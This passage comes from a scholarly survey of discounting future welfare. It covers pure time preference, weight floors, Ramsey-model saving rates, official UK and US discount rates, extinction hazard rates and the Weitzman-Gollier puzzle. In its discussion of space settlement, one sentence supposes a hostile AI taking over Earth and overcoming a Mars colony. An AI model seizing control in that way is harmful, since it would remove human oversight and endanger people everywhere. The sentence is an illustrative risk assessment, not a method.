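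The number of possible helpers strengthens Beard and Kaczmarek's case. Suppose that in one shaft either of two miners could save a third miner, and in another 200 miners could each save one of 100 others. Someone who refuses to help in the first shaft leaves the whole burden to one other person. In the second, 199 possible helpers remain, and 99 of them could also refuse without anybody dying. Beard and Kaczmarek think the duty to help is stronger in the first shaft, and that present people are in a similar position towards one another.

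These examples make a good case for considering who else can help. But if nobody in shaft B could move, the one-way tunnel would be no reason to favour shaft A. Beard and Kaczmarek acknowledge that it is unclear whether we would still have reason to favour the present if we somehow knew that later people wouldn't help those in need, and they leave the question for future work. Some things can also be done only now. If humanity dies out this century, nobody later can repair the loss, so the argument gives no reason to leave preventing extinction to later generations.

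Equal care would also be hard to achieve. If every generation fully cares for its own members, any concern from earlier generations gives later people more than an equal share. Taken strictly, the principle would rule out caring about the future at all, which Beard and Kaczmarek clearly do not intend.

In a third mining case, a miner climbing out of a collapsed shaft passes many trapped colleagues, whom she could help more easily than rescuers on the surface could. Beard and Kaczmarek think it would be unfair to leave her to do all the work merely because she is well placed. Present people are also well placed to help, since they can start investments that grow for centuries. Beard and Kaczmarek propose using the long-term interest rate to decide how much present people should sacrifice. Under this proposal, it is fair to expect them to make a sacrifice if it benefits the future by more than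 investing at that rate would, but they may refuse if the return is lower.

Over long periods this test is extremely strict. At an interest rate of 2%, a benefit 1,000 years away has to be about 400 million times as large as its cost, and one 10,000 years away about 10^86 times as large. Even Newberry's largest future, with 10^45 lives, falls far short. Such strictness is hard to reconcile with Beard and Kaczmarek's conclusion that a pure time preference would only slightly weaken the case for preventing extinction. Extinction would still be terrible at 2%, because a future with constant welfare would be worth 50 years of the world's present welfare. But a future of a million years would count for only 1/20,000 as much as it does without discounting. Their conclusion is more plausible if distant welfare keeps a substantial minimum weight.

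Beard and Kaczmarek think the dispute over whether this is really about time may be partly about terminology. They grant that each of their considerations, taken alone, might call for discounting something else, but they see all of them as consequences of our position in time. The argument about care gives people a positive reason to favour the present, while the argument about burdens only entitles them to refuse some sacrifices.

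### Identity, institutions and moral status

Other defences also rely on factors that correlate with time. According to Lloyd, Duncan Purves would discount the costs of policies that affect who is born, provided that nobody ends up with a life not worth living, because the later a person lives, the more likely she is to owe her existence to the policy and have some reason to be glad of it. Joseph Heath, in *Climate Ethics* (2017), argues that the standard objections to time preference are much less persuasive than philosophers suppose. He also compares generations to states, which take primary responsibility for people in their own territory because they are best placed to help them. That may be a sensible way to divide work, but a state's limited responsibility for its neighbours doesn't entitle it to harm them, for example by flooding their land.

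Unlike Mogensen, Floris (2026) argues in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future* that distant future people have a lower moral status at present. They are "expected persons", who are sufficiently likely to exist, and Floris thinks this gives them real rights against us. But being an expected person has value only because being a person does, so he infers that it confers a lower status. On his view, present people should therefore come first when equally weighty interests conflict. Feeding present people who can't get enough to eat, for example, would take priority over preventing equally serious climate damage two thousand years from now.

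This makes some priority a duty, but it doesn't produce an annual discount rate. Someone expected in 2150 and someone expected in the year 12,000 are both merely expected, so if their existence is likely enough, they get the same reduced weight. Floris also thinks large enough future interests can outweigh smaller present ones, and still regards protecting the distant future as a key moral priority.

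### Why Lloyd wants a weight floor

At a constant δ of 1%, saving one person today outweighs saving a billion people about 2,100 years from now. Even at 0.26%, the rate that Bunker requires, it outweighs saving a billion people about 8,000 years from now. Lloyd finds this extremely implausible and holds that no distance in time could make one life today more important than a billion later ones.

He therefore wants a weight floor, a positive level below which the weight never falls. His account of special obligations also supports a floor, because the tie between people who live close together in time may fade to almost nothing, but a general duty to save lives exists before any special ties and remains after they fade. Parfit's point about strangers also leads to a weight that declines to a floor.

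A floor can make a planner's choices inconsistent over time. Suppose a planner uses the weights from the kinship example, with a floor of 1% and the other 99 percentage points halving every 25 years. The planner can save either 100 people in year 300 or 150 people in year 325. The table shows how many lives saved immediately each option is worth, depending on when the planner decides.

| Year of decision | 100 people in year 300 | 150 people in year 325 |
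| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.02 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.39 | 1.79 |
| 200 | 7.19 | 6.14 |
| 300 | 100 | 75.75 |

At first both groups' weights are close to the floor, so the larger group ranks higher. As year 300 approaches, the smaller group's weight rises faster, and in about year 159 the ranking reverses, even though nobody has learned anything new. A constant discount rate never causes such a reversal, because the ratio between the two weights depends only on the 25 years between the groups.

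The planner in year 0 would therefore pay to lock in the plan to save 150 people, and a successor in year 200 would pay to undo it. Someone who controlled the lock could collect both payments and leave the outcome the same as if the plan had never been locked in. *Rationality and Future Discounting* (Ahmed 2018) makes a similar argument about people who discount their own futures. If they care about their future selves for both psychological continuity and psychological connectedness, the resulting discounting is open to exploitation. Broome thinks that policymaking that predictably reverses itself is not rational.

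Mogensen replies that inconsistency is a fault only within a single point of view. If one person believes something and another denies it, neither is inconsistent. The planners of year 0 and year 200 are different people with different relatives, so they may reasonably disagree. This reply works for the example in the table, but with other numbers the reversal can happen within one person's lifetime.

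Lloyd's defence covers that case. He imagines a morally perfect man setting up a charitable foundation to fund a museum for the discoveries of his wife, an archaeologist. A reliable oracle then tells the man that she will die in several decades and that he will marry a cancer researcher. He now has a reason to write a charter that ties the money to the museum forever, even though he knows his strongest obligations will later favour cancer research. Special obligations can therefore give even a perfect person a reason to restrict what he will later have good reason to do. The man might instead promise the money to his first wife, or tie up only part of it so he can still meet his later duties.

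This is a good answer to the charge that reversals are irrational, but reversals can still do a lot of damage. A society with a weight floor may make generous plans for distant people and then abandon those plans when nearer needs become pressing, as the planner in the table does. To prevent this, it would have to make commitments that its successors couldn't easily undo, and those successors would have a moral complaint against the commitments.

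### What a floor leaves of the far future

With a floor of 1%, 10^16 future lives still count for at least as much as 10^14 present ones, more than 12,000 times the number of people alive today. At Mogensen's 1/500 they count for 2 × 10^13. He accepts that concern for a large enough future population could dominate decisions about investment even after discounting for kinship. (If the future is endless, a floor also makes the total value of constant welfare infinite again.)

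Lloyd thinks that a low floor can still change what a philanthropist should do. Using figures from Greaves and MacAskill, he supposes that a $3,500 donation to the Against Malaria Foundation saves one life now. The most favourable estimate for reducing the risk of extinction from biotechnology is ten cents per year of life, or $7 for a life of seventy years, so the same donation would add 500 expected lives. Most of those lives would be very far away and have a weight close to the floor. If the floor is clearly below 1/500, the malaria charity is the better choice. Lloyd finds a floor that low reasonably plausible, while Mogensen's suggested minimum is exactly 1/500.

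The threshold depends on the size of the future. If the future contained 10,000 times as many lives and the reduction in risk were the same, $3,500 would add five million expected lives, and the malaria charity would be the better choice only if the floor were below one in five million.

Mogensen can't accept a floor that low, because he would have to value one of us above five million present strangers. Lloyd can accept a lower floor than Mogensen, since on his view strangers alive today are as near in time as anyone else. His claim that a billion distant lives always outweigh one present life only requires the floor to be at least one in a billion. At that level, 10^16 future lives would count for ten million present ones, far fewer than the number of people now alive. The 10^30 future lives that Newberry estimates would still count for 10^21 present ones.

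## Growth, saving and how much the present must give up

People who reject special ties to nearer generations may still discount future goods, because they expect later people to be richer. They count later people's welfare in full, but an extra $100 might buy a winter coat for someone today and only a slightly better dinner for someone in 2126.

British officials have had to make this distinction in health policy. A year of good health doesn't matter less to people when they are richer. The Green Book, the Treasury's guidance on public spending, therefore set a discount rate of 1.5% for health when its main rate was 3.5%. The two-point gap is the ηg term. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, recommended a single rate instead. Officials would convert health into money, let its price rise as incomes grow, and then discount it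 like everything else. If the price rises by 2% a year, the two methods give nearly the same answer.

### Why growth can't justify a constant rate

At 2% a year, 10,000 years of growth would multiply output by about 10^86. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to supply a million times the present output of the whole world. Growth must stop long before then, and when it does, ηg falls to zero.

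Suppose consumption per person grows at 2% a year for 500 years and then stays level, and η is 1. People will then be about 20,000 times richer than now, and an extra dollar will do 1/20,000 as much good. That fraction will be the same 10,000 years from now, whereas a constant 2% discount rate would by then have cut the dollar's weight to 10^-86. Settling space doesn't change this if population grows as much as output, because a civilisation that produces a thousand times as much for a thousand times as many people has the same consumption per person.

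If consumption instead falls by 1% a year for a century, the term is negative, and with η at 1.5 an extra dollar in 2126 does about 4.5 times as much good as one today. In *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) point out that unmanaged climate change could make future generations very poor. The right discount rate for a climate policy therefore depends partly on which policy governments choose, so an economist can't simply take the rate from outside the model. Freeman and Groom apply similar reasoning to projects that are useful mainly in disasters, such as pandemic preparedness, and recommend discounting them at 1.5% when the rate for ordinary projects is 3%.

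### Investing the money instead

Opportunity cost gives another reason to discount goods. Suppose a sea wall costs $1 million and will prevent $5 million of damage in 50 years. If the government could instead invest the money at 5% a year after inflation, it would have $11.5 million by then, enough to pay for the damage twice. Building the wall would then be a mistake even if everyone's welfare counts equally.

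In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, Arrow (1995) accepts this argument when the return on private capital is constant and the government can invest at that return. But governments usually pay for projects through taxes, which reduce private consumption as well as private investment. To the extent that a wall displaces consumption, society gives up that consumption rather than the return on capital.

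The argument also assumes that someone will keep the fund intact for 50 years and spend it on the people the flood harms. As Parfit's example of genetic deformities showed, the lower cost of compensating a later victim is irrelevant if nobody pays. Money also cannot compensate people the flood kills. The fund could still save other lives, and if it would save more than the wall, that is a good reason to invest. But if humanity dies out, nobody will be left to spend the money, however much it has grown, so the return on a safer investment is no reason to discount that loss.

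### How much equal weights would make us save

The best practical argument for a positive δ starts from how much people alive now would have to give up under equal weights. The economist Tjalling Koopmans developed the underlying mathematics in the 1960s, and his fellow economist Kenneth Arrow turned it into an argument about sacrifice in his 1995 lecture and in *Discounting, morality, and gaming* (1999).

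Arrow imagines a world with constant output, in which only the first generation can invest. Each unit it gives up produces a small benefit in every later period, forever. If all generations are weighted equally, the endless benefits always outweigh the sacrifice, so the first generation should give up almost everything.

This can happen even if the future is finite. Suppose people can invest only in the first year, each unit they give up yields 0.01 units a year afterwards, and η is 1. With δ at zero, they should give up 90% of that year's income if the benefits last a thousand years, and 99.99% if they last a million. With δ at 1%, they should give up nothing in either case.

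Ramsey's simplest growth model is less artificial, because people can invest at any time. Output is rK, where K is the stock of capital and r is its constant yearly return. People save a share s of output and consume the rest. The best value of s can be derived in three steps.

1. A dollar saved today grows to e^(rt) dollars after t years, and each of those has a weight of e^(−(δ + ηg)t). Under the best plan, nobody can gain by moving a dollar from one date to another, so r = δ + ηg. Consumption therefore grows at g = (r − δ)/η.
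2. Saving adds srK to capital each year, so capital, output and consumption all grow at the rate sr.
3. Setting the two growth rates equal gives s = (1 − δ/r)/η.

The table shows the best saving rate when capital returns 5% a year.

| δ | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 | η = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | No optimum | 67% | 50% | 25% |
| 1% | 80% | 53% | 40% | 20% |
| 3% | 40% | 27% | 20% | 10% |

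With δ at zero and η at 1, the formula gives a saving rate of 100%, which would mean people never consume anything. There is no best plan, because any lower rate is worse than a slightly higher one, whose faster growth eventually more than makes up for the consumption initially given up.

Arrow thought η was 1.5 or less, which would require people to save at least two-thirds of their income. He called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". Ramsey had also remarked that his rule required far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. Arrow concluded that δ must be positive, and very tentatively proposed about 1%.

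The world now saves roughly a quarter of its output. In the model, with a 5% return, raising that share to two-thirds would cut consumption by more than half at first, but consumption would then grow at 3.3% a year instead of 1.25%. After 39 years, people would be consuming more than if they had kept saving a quarter. People alive in those first decades, many of them poor, would bear the loss, and everyone later would gain.

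Arrow's remedy is also too weak for the problem he describes. At η = 1.5 and a 5% return, a δ of 1% lowers the saving rate only from 67% to 53%. Lowering it to 25% requires a δ of about 3.1%, which would give a life a thousand years from now almost no weight. If a saving rate of 53% is also unacceptable, δ must be much higher than Arrow wanted.

### Limiting sacrifice without discounting welfare

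One alternative is to raise η. With δ at zero, an η of 4 lowers saving to 25%, because people put less value on making their richer descendants richer still. But η also affects how much a society should redistribute now. At η = 4, an extra dollar counts 16 times as much for someone with half the income. Freeman and Groom put η for Britain between 1 and 1.5, and recommend 1.25 for both discounting and inequality today, which makes the ratio 2.4 rather than 16. Anyone who raises η to 4 to spare the present generation must therefore accept much larger transfers from today's rich to today's poor, or explain why inequality matters more between generations than within one.

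The model's assumption of constant returns is also doubtful. In most economies, each additional machine adds less than the one before, and better technology raises incomes even without more saving. In a standard growth model with both features, the long-run saving rate is

s = a(g + d)/(δ + ηg + d)

where a is capital's share of income, d is the rate at which capital wears out, and g is growth from technology. With a at 30%, d at 5%, g at 2% and η at 1.5, a δ of zero calls for saving 26% of output, including the cost of replacing worn-out capital. That is close to what the world already saves. Arrow's figure of two-thirds therefore depends heavily on the assumption that returns never diminish.

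Equal weights could still be very demanding, because research, space settlement or protection against extinction might keep producing large benefits long after factories had stopped. Joseph Heath, who defends time preference, worries that planners could go on investing forever without ever enjoying the results. A positive δ doesn't always prevent this. If η is 0.5 and capital returns 5%, Ramsey's model has no best plan unless δ is above 2.5%.

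A limit on what morality can demand deals with the problem more directly. As Parfit argued, such a limit gives no reason to treat later people as less important. It also works better than a discount rate, because the sacrifice a given δ requires varies with the return on capital. With δ at 1% and η at 1.5, Ramsey's model requires people to save 33% of their income if capital returns 2%, and 60% if it returns 10%. If capital returns less than 1%, they should consume some of the capital they inherited. A rule that nobody has to give up more than, for example, a fifth of their income protects people at any rate of return. They can use that fifth wherever it does the most good, including in the distant future. The main difficulty is deciding where to set the limit.

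Arrow ends up near this position. He suggests that people have obligations both to others and to themselves, so a generation may give its own welfare more weight than that of later generations, while treating all distant generations alike. But each generation controls only its own saving, so it has to guess what its successors will do with the capital they inherit. Arrow argues that the result is much the same as if everyone discounted at a constant rate.

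For example, suppose capital returns 4%, η is 2, a generation lasts 25 years, and each generation gives every later one half the weight it gives itself. If each generation correctly predicts what the next will do, consumption grows at about 1.5% a year, the same rate as if everyone had a δ of about 1.1%. Arrow takes this kind of result as a foundation for pure time preference. The result could explain why societies save as though they discounted later welfare, but it doesn't justify valuing a life in 3000 below one in 2200, since every generation before 2200 gives both equal weight.

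### What official and market rates measure

Britain builds its official discount rate mainly from Ramsey's formula. Its old rate of 3.5% combined a δ of 0.5%, an η of 1, growth of 2% and 1 percentage point for catastrophic risk. Freeman and Groom lowered growth to 1.5%, raised η to 1.25 and subtracted half a point for the chance of rare economic disasters, which gives 1.875%. After comparing this with bond yields, surveys and other countries' guidance, they settled on 2% and added 1 point because most projects share some of the economy's risks. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, the government adopted the resulting 3% in its 2026 Budget and will review the rate every five years.

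Only half a percentage point of that 3% is pure time preference. Freeman and Groom also recommend lower rates for more distant effects, 2.5% from year 31 and 2.25% from year 76, largely because long-run growth is uncertain. For effects more than 125 years away, they advise officials to analyse welfare directly instead of using a standard rate, because small errors compound so much over such periods.

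US policy has changed more abruptly. In 2003, Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on regulation, set discount rates of 7% for effects on investment and 3% for effects on consumption, as EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains. The 2023 version replaced both with 2%, falling gradually to 1.1% for effects in the 2160s, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The budget office withdrew that version in February 2025 and restored the 2003 one, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records.

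| Guidance | Discount rate | Value today of $1 million in 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US, 2003 version, restored in 2025 | 7% | $131,000 |
| US, 2003 version, restored in 2025 | 3% | $412,000 |
| US, 2023 version | 2% | $552,000 |
| UK, before the 2026 change | 3.5% | $356,000 |
| UK, after the 2026 change | 3% | $412,000 |

Over a century the differences are much larger. A benefit of $1 million is worth about $52,000 today at 3%, but only $1,150 at 7%.

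The 7% rate came from studies of corporate returns, which include a reward for risk. Arrow thought rates this high were indefensible even as a description of what capital earns, since short-term US Treasury bills returned only 1% on average after inflation between 1889 and 1978. More recent yields on safe government debt are closer to 2%. OMB's *Circular A-94 Appendix D* (2023), from the same budget office, starts with a real yield of 1.7% on ten-year Treasury bonds, based on data from 1993 to 2022, and adds 0.3 percentage points to match a different measure of inflation. In June 2026, inflation-linked British government bonds yielded 1.7% over ten years and 2.2% over thirty.

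These yields reflect how much people will pay now for money later, given their impatience, their expectations of growth and their attitude to risk. Central banks can also move yields by buying bonds. Future people can't take part in these markets. Chichilnisky and colleagues argue that such rates result from many individual choices in imperfect markets and rarely give the ethical valuations that policymakers need.

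Few bonds last longer than 50 years, but some property contracts do. In Britain and Singapore, people can buy a home outright or buy a fixed-term lease, sometimes for 999 years. A 2015 study by the economists Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel found that homes with 100-year leases sold for at least 10% less than otherwise similar homes that buyers would own forever, which implies a discount rate below 2.6% for income more than a century away. At 7% with constant rents, the gap would be only about 0.1%. Buyers clearly pay a substantial amount for income from the 2100s, but that needn't mean they care about the people who will be alive then. Someone who cares only about herself can pay more for permanent ownership because she expects the next buyer to pay more for it too.

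## Extinction risk and uncertainty about the right rate

A planner who counts everyone's welfare equally should still multiply future welfare by the probability that people survive to have it. If humanity dies out in 2300, a sea wall built to last until 2400 protects nobody in its final century. Neither growth nor market returns measure the probability of survival.

Suppose civilisation faces a constant hazard rate, h, the probability each year that it ends. Its chance of lasting t years is about e^(−ht), so the expected value of welfare in year t is e^(−ht) times what it would be if civilisation were certain to survive. δ enters the sum in the same way, so a planner who sets δ at 0.1% and h at zero gets the same totals as one who sets δ at zero and h at 0.1%. If both rates are positive, the combined discount rate is δ + h.

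Stern's 0.1% is an annual hazard rate. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this rate gives humanity only about a 90% chance of surviving a century. The risk can't have been that high for most of our past, because Homo sapiens has existed for over 200,000 years, and at 0.1% a year the chance of lasting that long is about 10^-87. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that humanity would last at least another 87,000 years on average if it faced only natural risks, which implies a natural hazard of about 0.001% a year or less. Nearly all of Stern's figure must therefore come from human-made dangers, such as nuclear weapons.

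Estimates of the total risk vary widely. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, whom *Extinction risk and longtermism* also cites, thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, or about 0.18% a year. His estimate also includes disasters that permanently ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone. The astronomer Martin Rees has given civilisation a 50% chance of not surviving the century, or about 0.7% a year.

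### How a hazard differs from a moral weight

New evidence can change a hazard rate. Suppose we learned that humanity would certainly be alive in a thousand years. A planner with a δ of zero and a hazard rate of 0.1% would then raise the weight of a life at that date from 0.37 to 1. A planner with a δ of 0.1% and no hazard rate would keep the weight at 0.37, because this planner cares less about later lives even when they are certain to exist.

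Policy can also change the risk of extinction. If welfare stays constant until extinction, the future is worth 1/(δ + h) years of present welfare, where δ is the annual rate of pure time discounting and h is the annual extinction risk. With δ at zero and h at 0.1%, the future is worth 1,000 years, and permanently halving h adds another 1,000. With δ at 1%, halving h raises the total only from 91 years to 95.

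The extra thousand years exist only because the hazard fell, so officials can't value them with the old survival odds. Halving the hazard raises the chance that anyone is alive in 5,000 years from 0.7% to 8%. An official who discounted the programme's benefits at the original 0.1% would miss most of what it achieves. A high hazard can also make a project more valuable. For example, a refuge where a few thousand people could survive a nuclear war is worth building only because such a war might happen.

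Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that recognising the risk of extinction may make people less willing to prevent it. Their model has two yearly risks, the risk m that an individual dies and the risk M that everyone does. A selfish person multiplies next year's welfare by (1 − m)(1 − M) and so treats the two risks alike. Someone who cares about a whole family line multiplies it by (1 − m)(1 − M)(1 + b), where b is the birth rate. If births exactly replace deaths, only 1 − M remains, because children can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction.

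Suppose m is 1% and people revise their estimate of M from 0.1% to 1%. The selfish person's discount rate rises from about 1.1% to 2%, while the rate for a stable family line rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. The effect depends on uncertainty about when humanity will end. If everyone knew the exact year, the risk of extinction would be no reason to discount anything before then.

Growiec and Prettner infer that greater danger makes people more impatient and so weakens their incentive to prevent it, but their model doesn't include spending on prevention. They also make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk. That exception covers most of the cases that matter, since few people would fund a safety programme they expected to fail. Their inference is more convincing for slow projects, because research that will take fifty years to make anyone safer is worth less if humanity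 may not last that long.

### What reducing the risk is worth

Ord used a simple model in *The Precipice* (2020) to make the incentive explicit. In this model, every century of human life has the same value, v, and humanity has the same probability q of dying out in each. The future is worth v(1 − q)/q, or four centuries of present welfare if q is 20% and 999 if it is 0.1%. The philosopher David Thorstad develops the model in *High risk, low reward*. He considers a case in which people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged.

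1. The chance of surviving this century rises by fq.
2. If humanity survives, it gets this century plus the expected value of what follows, which is v + v(1 − q)/q = v/q.
3. The reduction is therefore worth fq × v/q = fv.

The level of risk cancels out because a higher risk means more danger to remove but less of a future to save. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk is 20% or 2%, and even removing all of it is worth only one century. If a century contains ten billion lives, a programme that removes a trillionth of the risk saves a hundredth of a life. Growiec and Prettner's conclusion does hold for each percentage point of risk, since removing one point is worth 0.05 centuries when the risk is 20% and 0.5 when it is 2%.

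The future is worth more if later centuries are better or more populous than this one. The table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's extinction risk, measured in centuries of present welfare, if the Nth century from now is worth N, N² or N³ times as much as the present one. Cubic growth could come from a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions at a steady speed.

| Growth in value | Risk of 20% per century | 2% | 0.2% |
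| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

Thorstad concludes that people who think extinction risk is high have less reason to treat reducing it as overwhelmingly important. Anyone who wants to reject that priority could also appeal to persistently high risk instead of a positive δ, and so avoid the moral objections to discounting welfare.

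Ord expects the risk to fall if humanity gets through the present dangerous period, which the astronomer Carl Sagan called the "time of perils". Such a fall would greatly increase the value of getting through it. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.01% afterwards, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the cut is worth 27, and if it lasts fifty, only 0.1. Thorstad compares humanity to someone who faces a 20% chance of dying every day. If the danger lasts a weekend, they should do almost anything to survive it. If it lasts a year, their chance of surviving is about 10^-35, and they would do better to enjoy the time they have.

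Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall quickly and far enough. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they say little about how that would happen. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety because extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose. Thorstad replies that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people who worry about extinction worry about new technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at only one in 10,000 per century. A hostile AI that could take over the Earth could probably overcome a colony on Mars too. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI could itself end the dangerous period.

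These doubts are reasonable, but they matter less than they seem to. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of a two-century dangerous period followed by a risk of 0.01% should still value the cut at 16 centuries or more, which is a tenth of 160 centuries. To bring the value down to one century, Thorstad would have to show that the chance of such a fall in risk is below 1%, which his arguments don't show.

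### Why uncertainty favours the lowest rate

Averaging over possibilities in this way also changes the discount rate. Suppose you think the hazard rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% a year. The average is 0.505%, but humanity's chance of surviving for many years is higher than that average implies.

| Years from now | Weight at 1% | Weight at 0.01% | Average of the two weights | Weight at the average rate |
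| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.006 |
| 10,000 | 4 × 10^-44 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 10^-22 |

The average of the weights is the correct figure because there is a 50% chance that the hazard is low, in which case humanity will probably survive a thousand years. A weight of 0.45 in year 1,000 corresponds to a constant rate of about 0.08%. By year 10,000 the equivalent constant rate is 0.017%. It keeps falling towards 0.01% because, if people are still alive in year 1,000, the hazard was almost certainly the low one.

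Martin Weitzman makes this argument about interest rates in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998). He considers several possible long-run returns on capital and averages the discount weights they imply. If a scenario's rate exceeds the lowest rate by d, its weight shrinks as e^(−dt) relative to the weight of the lowest-rate scenario, so the average eventually depends almost entirely on the lowest rate.

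This requires the unknown rate to persist. If the hazard were drawn anew each year, with equal chances of 1% and 0.01%, good and bad years would even out, and the chance of surviving 1,000 years would be only 0.006. Weitzman makes a similar point about interest rates that drift back very slowly to a known average. His result holds for centuries but can fail over millennia.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests giving Stern's and Ng's estimates equal credence. If Ng's rate is 0.01%, a life 10,000 years from now has an average weight of 0.18, about 4,000 times its weight at Stern's rate alone. If there is also some chance that the hazard will eventually disappear, the average weight never falls below the probability that humanity reaches that state and survives. This weight floor comes from the chance of survival rather than from a duty to strangers.

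### The Weitzman-Gollier puzzle

For money, the economist Christian Gollier showed that an apparently equivalent calculation gives the opposite result. Suppose capital will return either 1% or 5% a year, with equal probability, and a project costs $1 now and pays $10 in a century. Weitzman would convert the payment into today's money. The average discount weight is 0.187, so the payment is worth $1.87 and the project is worthwhile. Gollier would convert the cost into future money. If people invested the dollar instead, they would have either $2.72 or $148 after a century, an average of $75.57, so the project looks bad. As the period gets longer, Weitzman's effective rate falls towards 1% and Gollier's rises towards 5%.

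Gollier and Weitzman (2009) resolved the puzzle together in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* An extra dollar does less good in the 5% world, where people will be much richer in a century, so each outcome has to be weighted by its probability and by how much good an extra dollar does there. If η is 1 and people save optimally, the low-return world gets 98% of the weight in Gollier's calculation. With these weights, the invested dollar is worth $5.34 on average, less than the project's $10, and both methods recommend the project. The appropriate rate falls towards the lowest possible one.

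Freeman (2010) also sided with Weitzman, showing that Gollier's original rule can reject projects that raise expected welfare. The correction can strengthen Weitzman's result. *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman 2009) sets δ at zero and η at 3. In its model, people in the 1% world consume a fifth as much from the start as people in the 5% world, so an extra dollar does them 125 times as much good. The effective rate over a century falls from about 1.7% to 1.01%.

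The puzzle doesn't arise for extinction risk, because nobody has to choose between present and future money. The chance that humanity is alive in year 1,000 is the average of its chances under each possible hazard rate.

Averaging is much harder to justify when people are unsure about δ itself. Weitzman also applied it to an uncertain rate of pure time preference, and found that even a tiny chance of a rate near zero could make the expected harm from climate change very large. But suppose you are undecided between a δ of zero and a δ of 1%. If both views give a present life a value of 1, a life in year 1,000 is worth 0.5 on average. If both views instead give a life in year 1,000 a value of 1, a present life is worth 1 on the first view and about 22,000 on the second. On average, a present life is then worth about 11,000 lives in year 1,000, rather than two. Neither moral view determines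 which life should be the common unit. Uncertainty about extinction therefore supports a low long-run rate far better than uncertainty about ethics does.

### When later events erase what we do

An act can lose its influence in other ways. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Spending it on public health programmes would gain about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it to reduce the risk that humanity dies out within 1,000 years would matter to later centuries only until some event makes it irrelevant whether humanity survived that long. One such event is a later extinction. Another is replacement, since if humans died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth or come from elsewhere. If h is now the combined yearly rate of these events, the chance that the money still makes a difference t years after the first thousand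 is e^(−ht).

Tarsney deliberately chooses pessimistic figures. He assumes that if humanity devoted all its labour to survival for a thousand years, it would raise its chance of surviving that period by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10^-14. If people stay on Earth and together live six billion healthy years of life per year, the expected gain is about 0.00012/h healthy years. In a second version, people spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports 300 million of them. The table compares both versions with the public health programmes, which score 1.

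| Average time between erasing events | Earth only | With space settlement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,200 |
| 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 100 million years | 1.2 | 4.5 × 10^11 |

If people settle space, reducing extinction risk is better than the public health programmes when h is below about 0.0135% a year, or one event in 7,400 years. If people stay on Earth, h has to be below 0.0000012% a year, or one event in 83 million years. At Stern's 0.1%, the public health programmes are better by a wide margin in both cases.

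The Earth-only result depends heavily on Tarsney's pessimistic assumptions. If $1 million raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion and the Solar System supported 100 times as much welfare as it does now, reducing the risk would be the better option at any h below about 0.6% a year, a range that includes Stern's figure.

Tarsney also thinks we shouldn't pick a single value for h. As in Weitzman's argument, the lowest rates dominate the average. A 1% chance of space settlement with one erasing event every 100,000 years is enough to make reducing the risk about 330 times as good as the public health programmes. With one event every 100 million years, a one-in-a-billion chance would be enough. Tarsney accepts that the case for the far future may rest on probabilities this small. Whether we may neglect them is a separate dispute.

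### Discounting only when deciding

Some people who reject δ would still discount in practice. They would weigh everyone equally when judging outcomes but use a discount rate to make decisions, because our influence over the future fades. On this view, the lives of people in 2026 mattered as much as anyone's, but Cleopatra's adviser had no reason to think about them because he couldn't have predicted how his advice would affect them.

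This proposal handles Cowen and Parfit's example better than δ does. If the adviser had somehow known that the dessert would kill someone in 2026, his influence wouldn't have faded, so the death would count in full, whereas a positive δ would still discount it.

But our influence on the future doesn't necessarily fade as the future becomes more uncertain. Suppose a vaccine programme is expected to save 100 lives a century from now and will also have countless unforeseeable side effects. If these are as likely to be good as bad, they make the result harder to predict but leave the expected benefit at 100 lives. Discounting is appropriate only if the benefit itself is likely to disappear, for example because someone would have invented the vaccine soon anyway.

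Benefits also disappear at very different rates, so Parfit's objection to discounting uncertain effects at one fixed rate still holds. For example, a government can reverse a tax cut within five years, but extinction is permanent. Weitzman's argument also applies because nobody knows exactly how fast a given effect will fade, so the right rate for each kind of act should fall with time. Officials who have already multiplied a benefit by its chance of lasting must not discount it again for the same uncertainty.

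Under a simpler rule, each generation would look after its children and grandchildren and leave later people to the care of their own parents and grandparents. Like Beard and Kaczmarek's appeal to later helpers, this rule gives no reason to put off work that only the present generation can do, such as preventing extinction this century.

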